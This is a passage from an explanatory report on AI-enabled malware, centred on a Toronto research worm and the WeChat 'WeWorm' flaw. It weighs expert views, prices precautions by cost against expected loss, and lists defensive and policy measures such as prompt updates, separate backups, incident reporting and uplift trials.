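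*Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, from the technology advisory firm Forrester, adds that the Toronto team deliberately left out features for hiding the worm, and that criminals would include them. This is true, but those features wouldn't have made much difference in the Toronto test, because the network had nothing to detect an intruder. They would matter more on a defended network.

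Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, writes in Live Science that not all experts think people should panic about the Toronto worm. Calif is optimistic about defence, arguing that AI helps people find and fix flaws quickly and that there are more "good guys" than bad ones. But outnumbering attackers doesn't guarantee safety, because defenders have to protect every important system and an attacker needs only one way in. Calif's argument is strongest for services like WeChat, where one company can protect everyone at once, and weakest for the neglected devices that worry Papernot.

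### What to do now and what should wait

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose a serious account takeover would cost a company $2 million. A measure costing $4,000 a year pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a takeover by 0.2 percentage points, while one costing $400,000 a year has to cut it by 20 points. A convincing demo can easily justify the cheaper measure, especially if that measure also stops ordinary criminals, but the more expensive one needs far better evidence.

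Several precautions are cheap enough to take on a demo alone:

- Install updates promptly, including on phones and messaging apps.
- Use different passwords for different accounts, turn on two-factor authentication, and keep management pages off the public internet. These steps would have blocked the way in that Amazon's attackers used.
- Keep backups separate from the main network, since Amazon's attackers went looking for backup servers.
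- Remove unnecessary contacts from messaging apps, lower payment limits, and keep sensitive business off accounts that don't need it.
- Agree on a second way to reach staff if the usual app becomes unsafe.
- Use AI to look for weaknesses in your own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise of this kind on the institute's own cloud platform.

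Updates and strong passwords wouldn't have stopped WeWorm before Tencent acted, because the flaw had no fix and the attack needed no password. The advice about contacts, payments and backup channels helps more against that kind of attack, because it limits the damage after a takeover.

Governments can also take steps that would be useful even if Calif is wrong about novices. Papernot recommends mandatory reporting of security incidents, since researchers now learn only what AI developers choose to release. Paying for more uplift trials would help, provided the results arrive in time. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such trials, and they describe emerging solutions such as standard libraries of tasks. With tasks and procedures ready, researchers could start testing a new model within days instead of designing a trial from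 scratch.

Bigger decisions should wait for better evidence. A company shouldn't replace its messaging system or buy an expensive security product because a vendor says novices are about to build worms, and a government shouldn't permanently restrict security research or access to AI for that reason. A trial in which less skilled people built working exploits with AI, or a confirmed attack in which they did, would be a much better reason. Temporary measures that are easy to reverse need less evidence.

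Releasing a powerful open model is different because the developer can't take it back. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving vetted defenders access four months before such a release. The median respondent in each group thought this would reduce the risk, though several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. During those months, the developer could also run an uplift trial on the model without its safeguards, then use the results to decide whether to release it.
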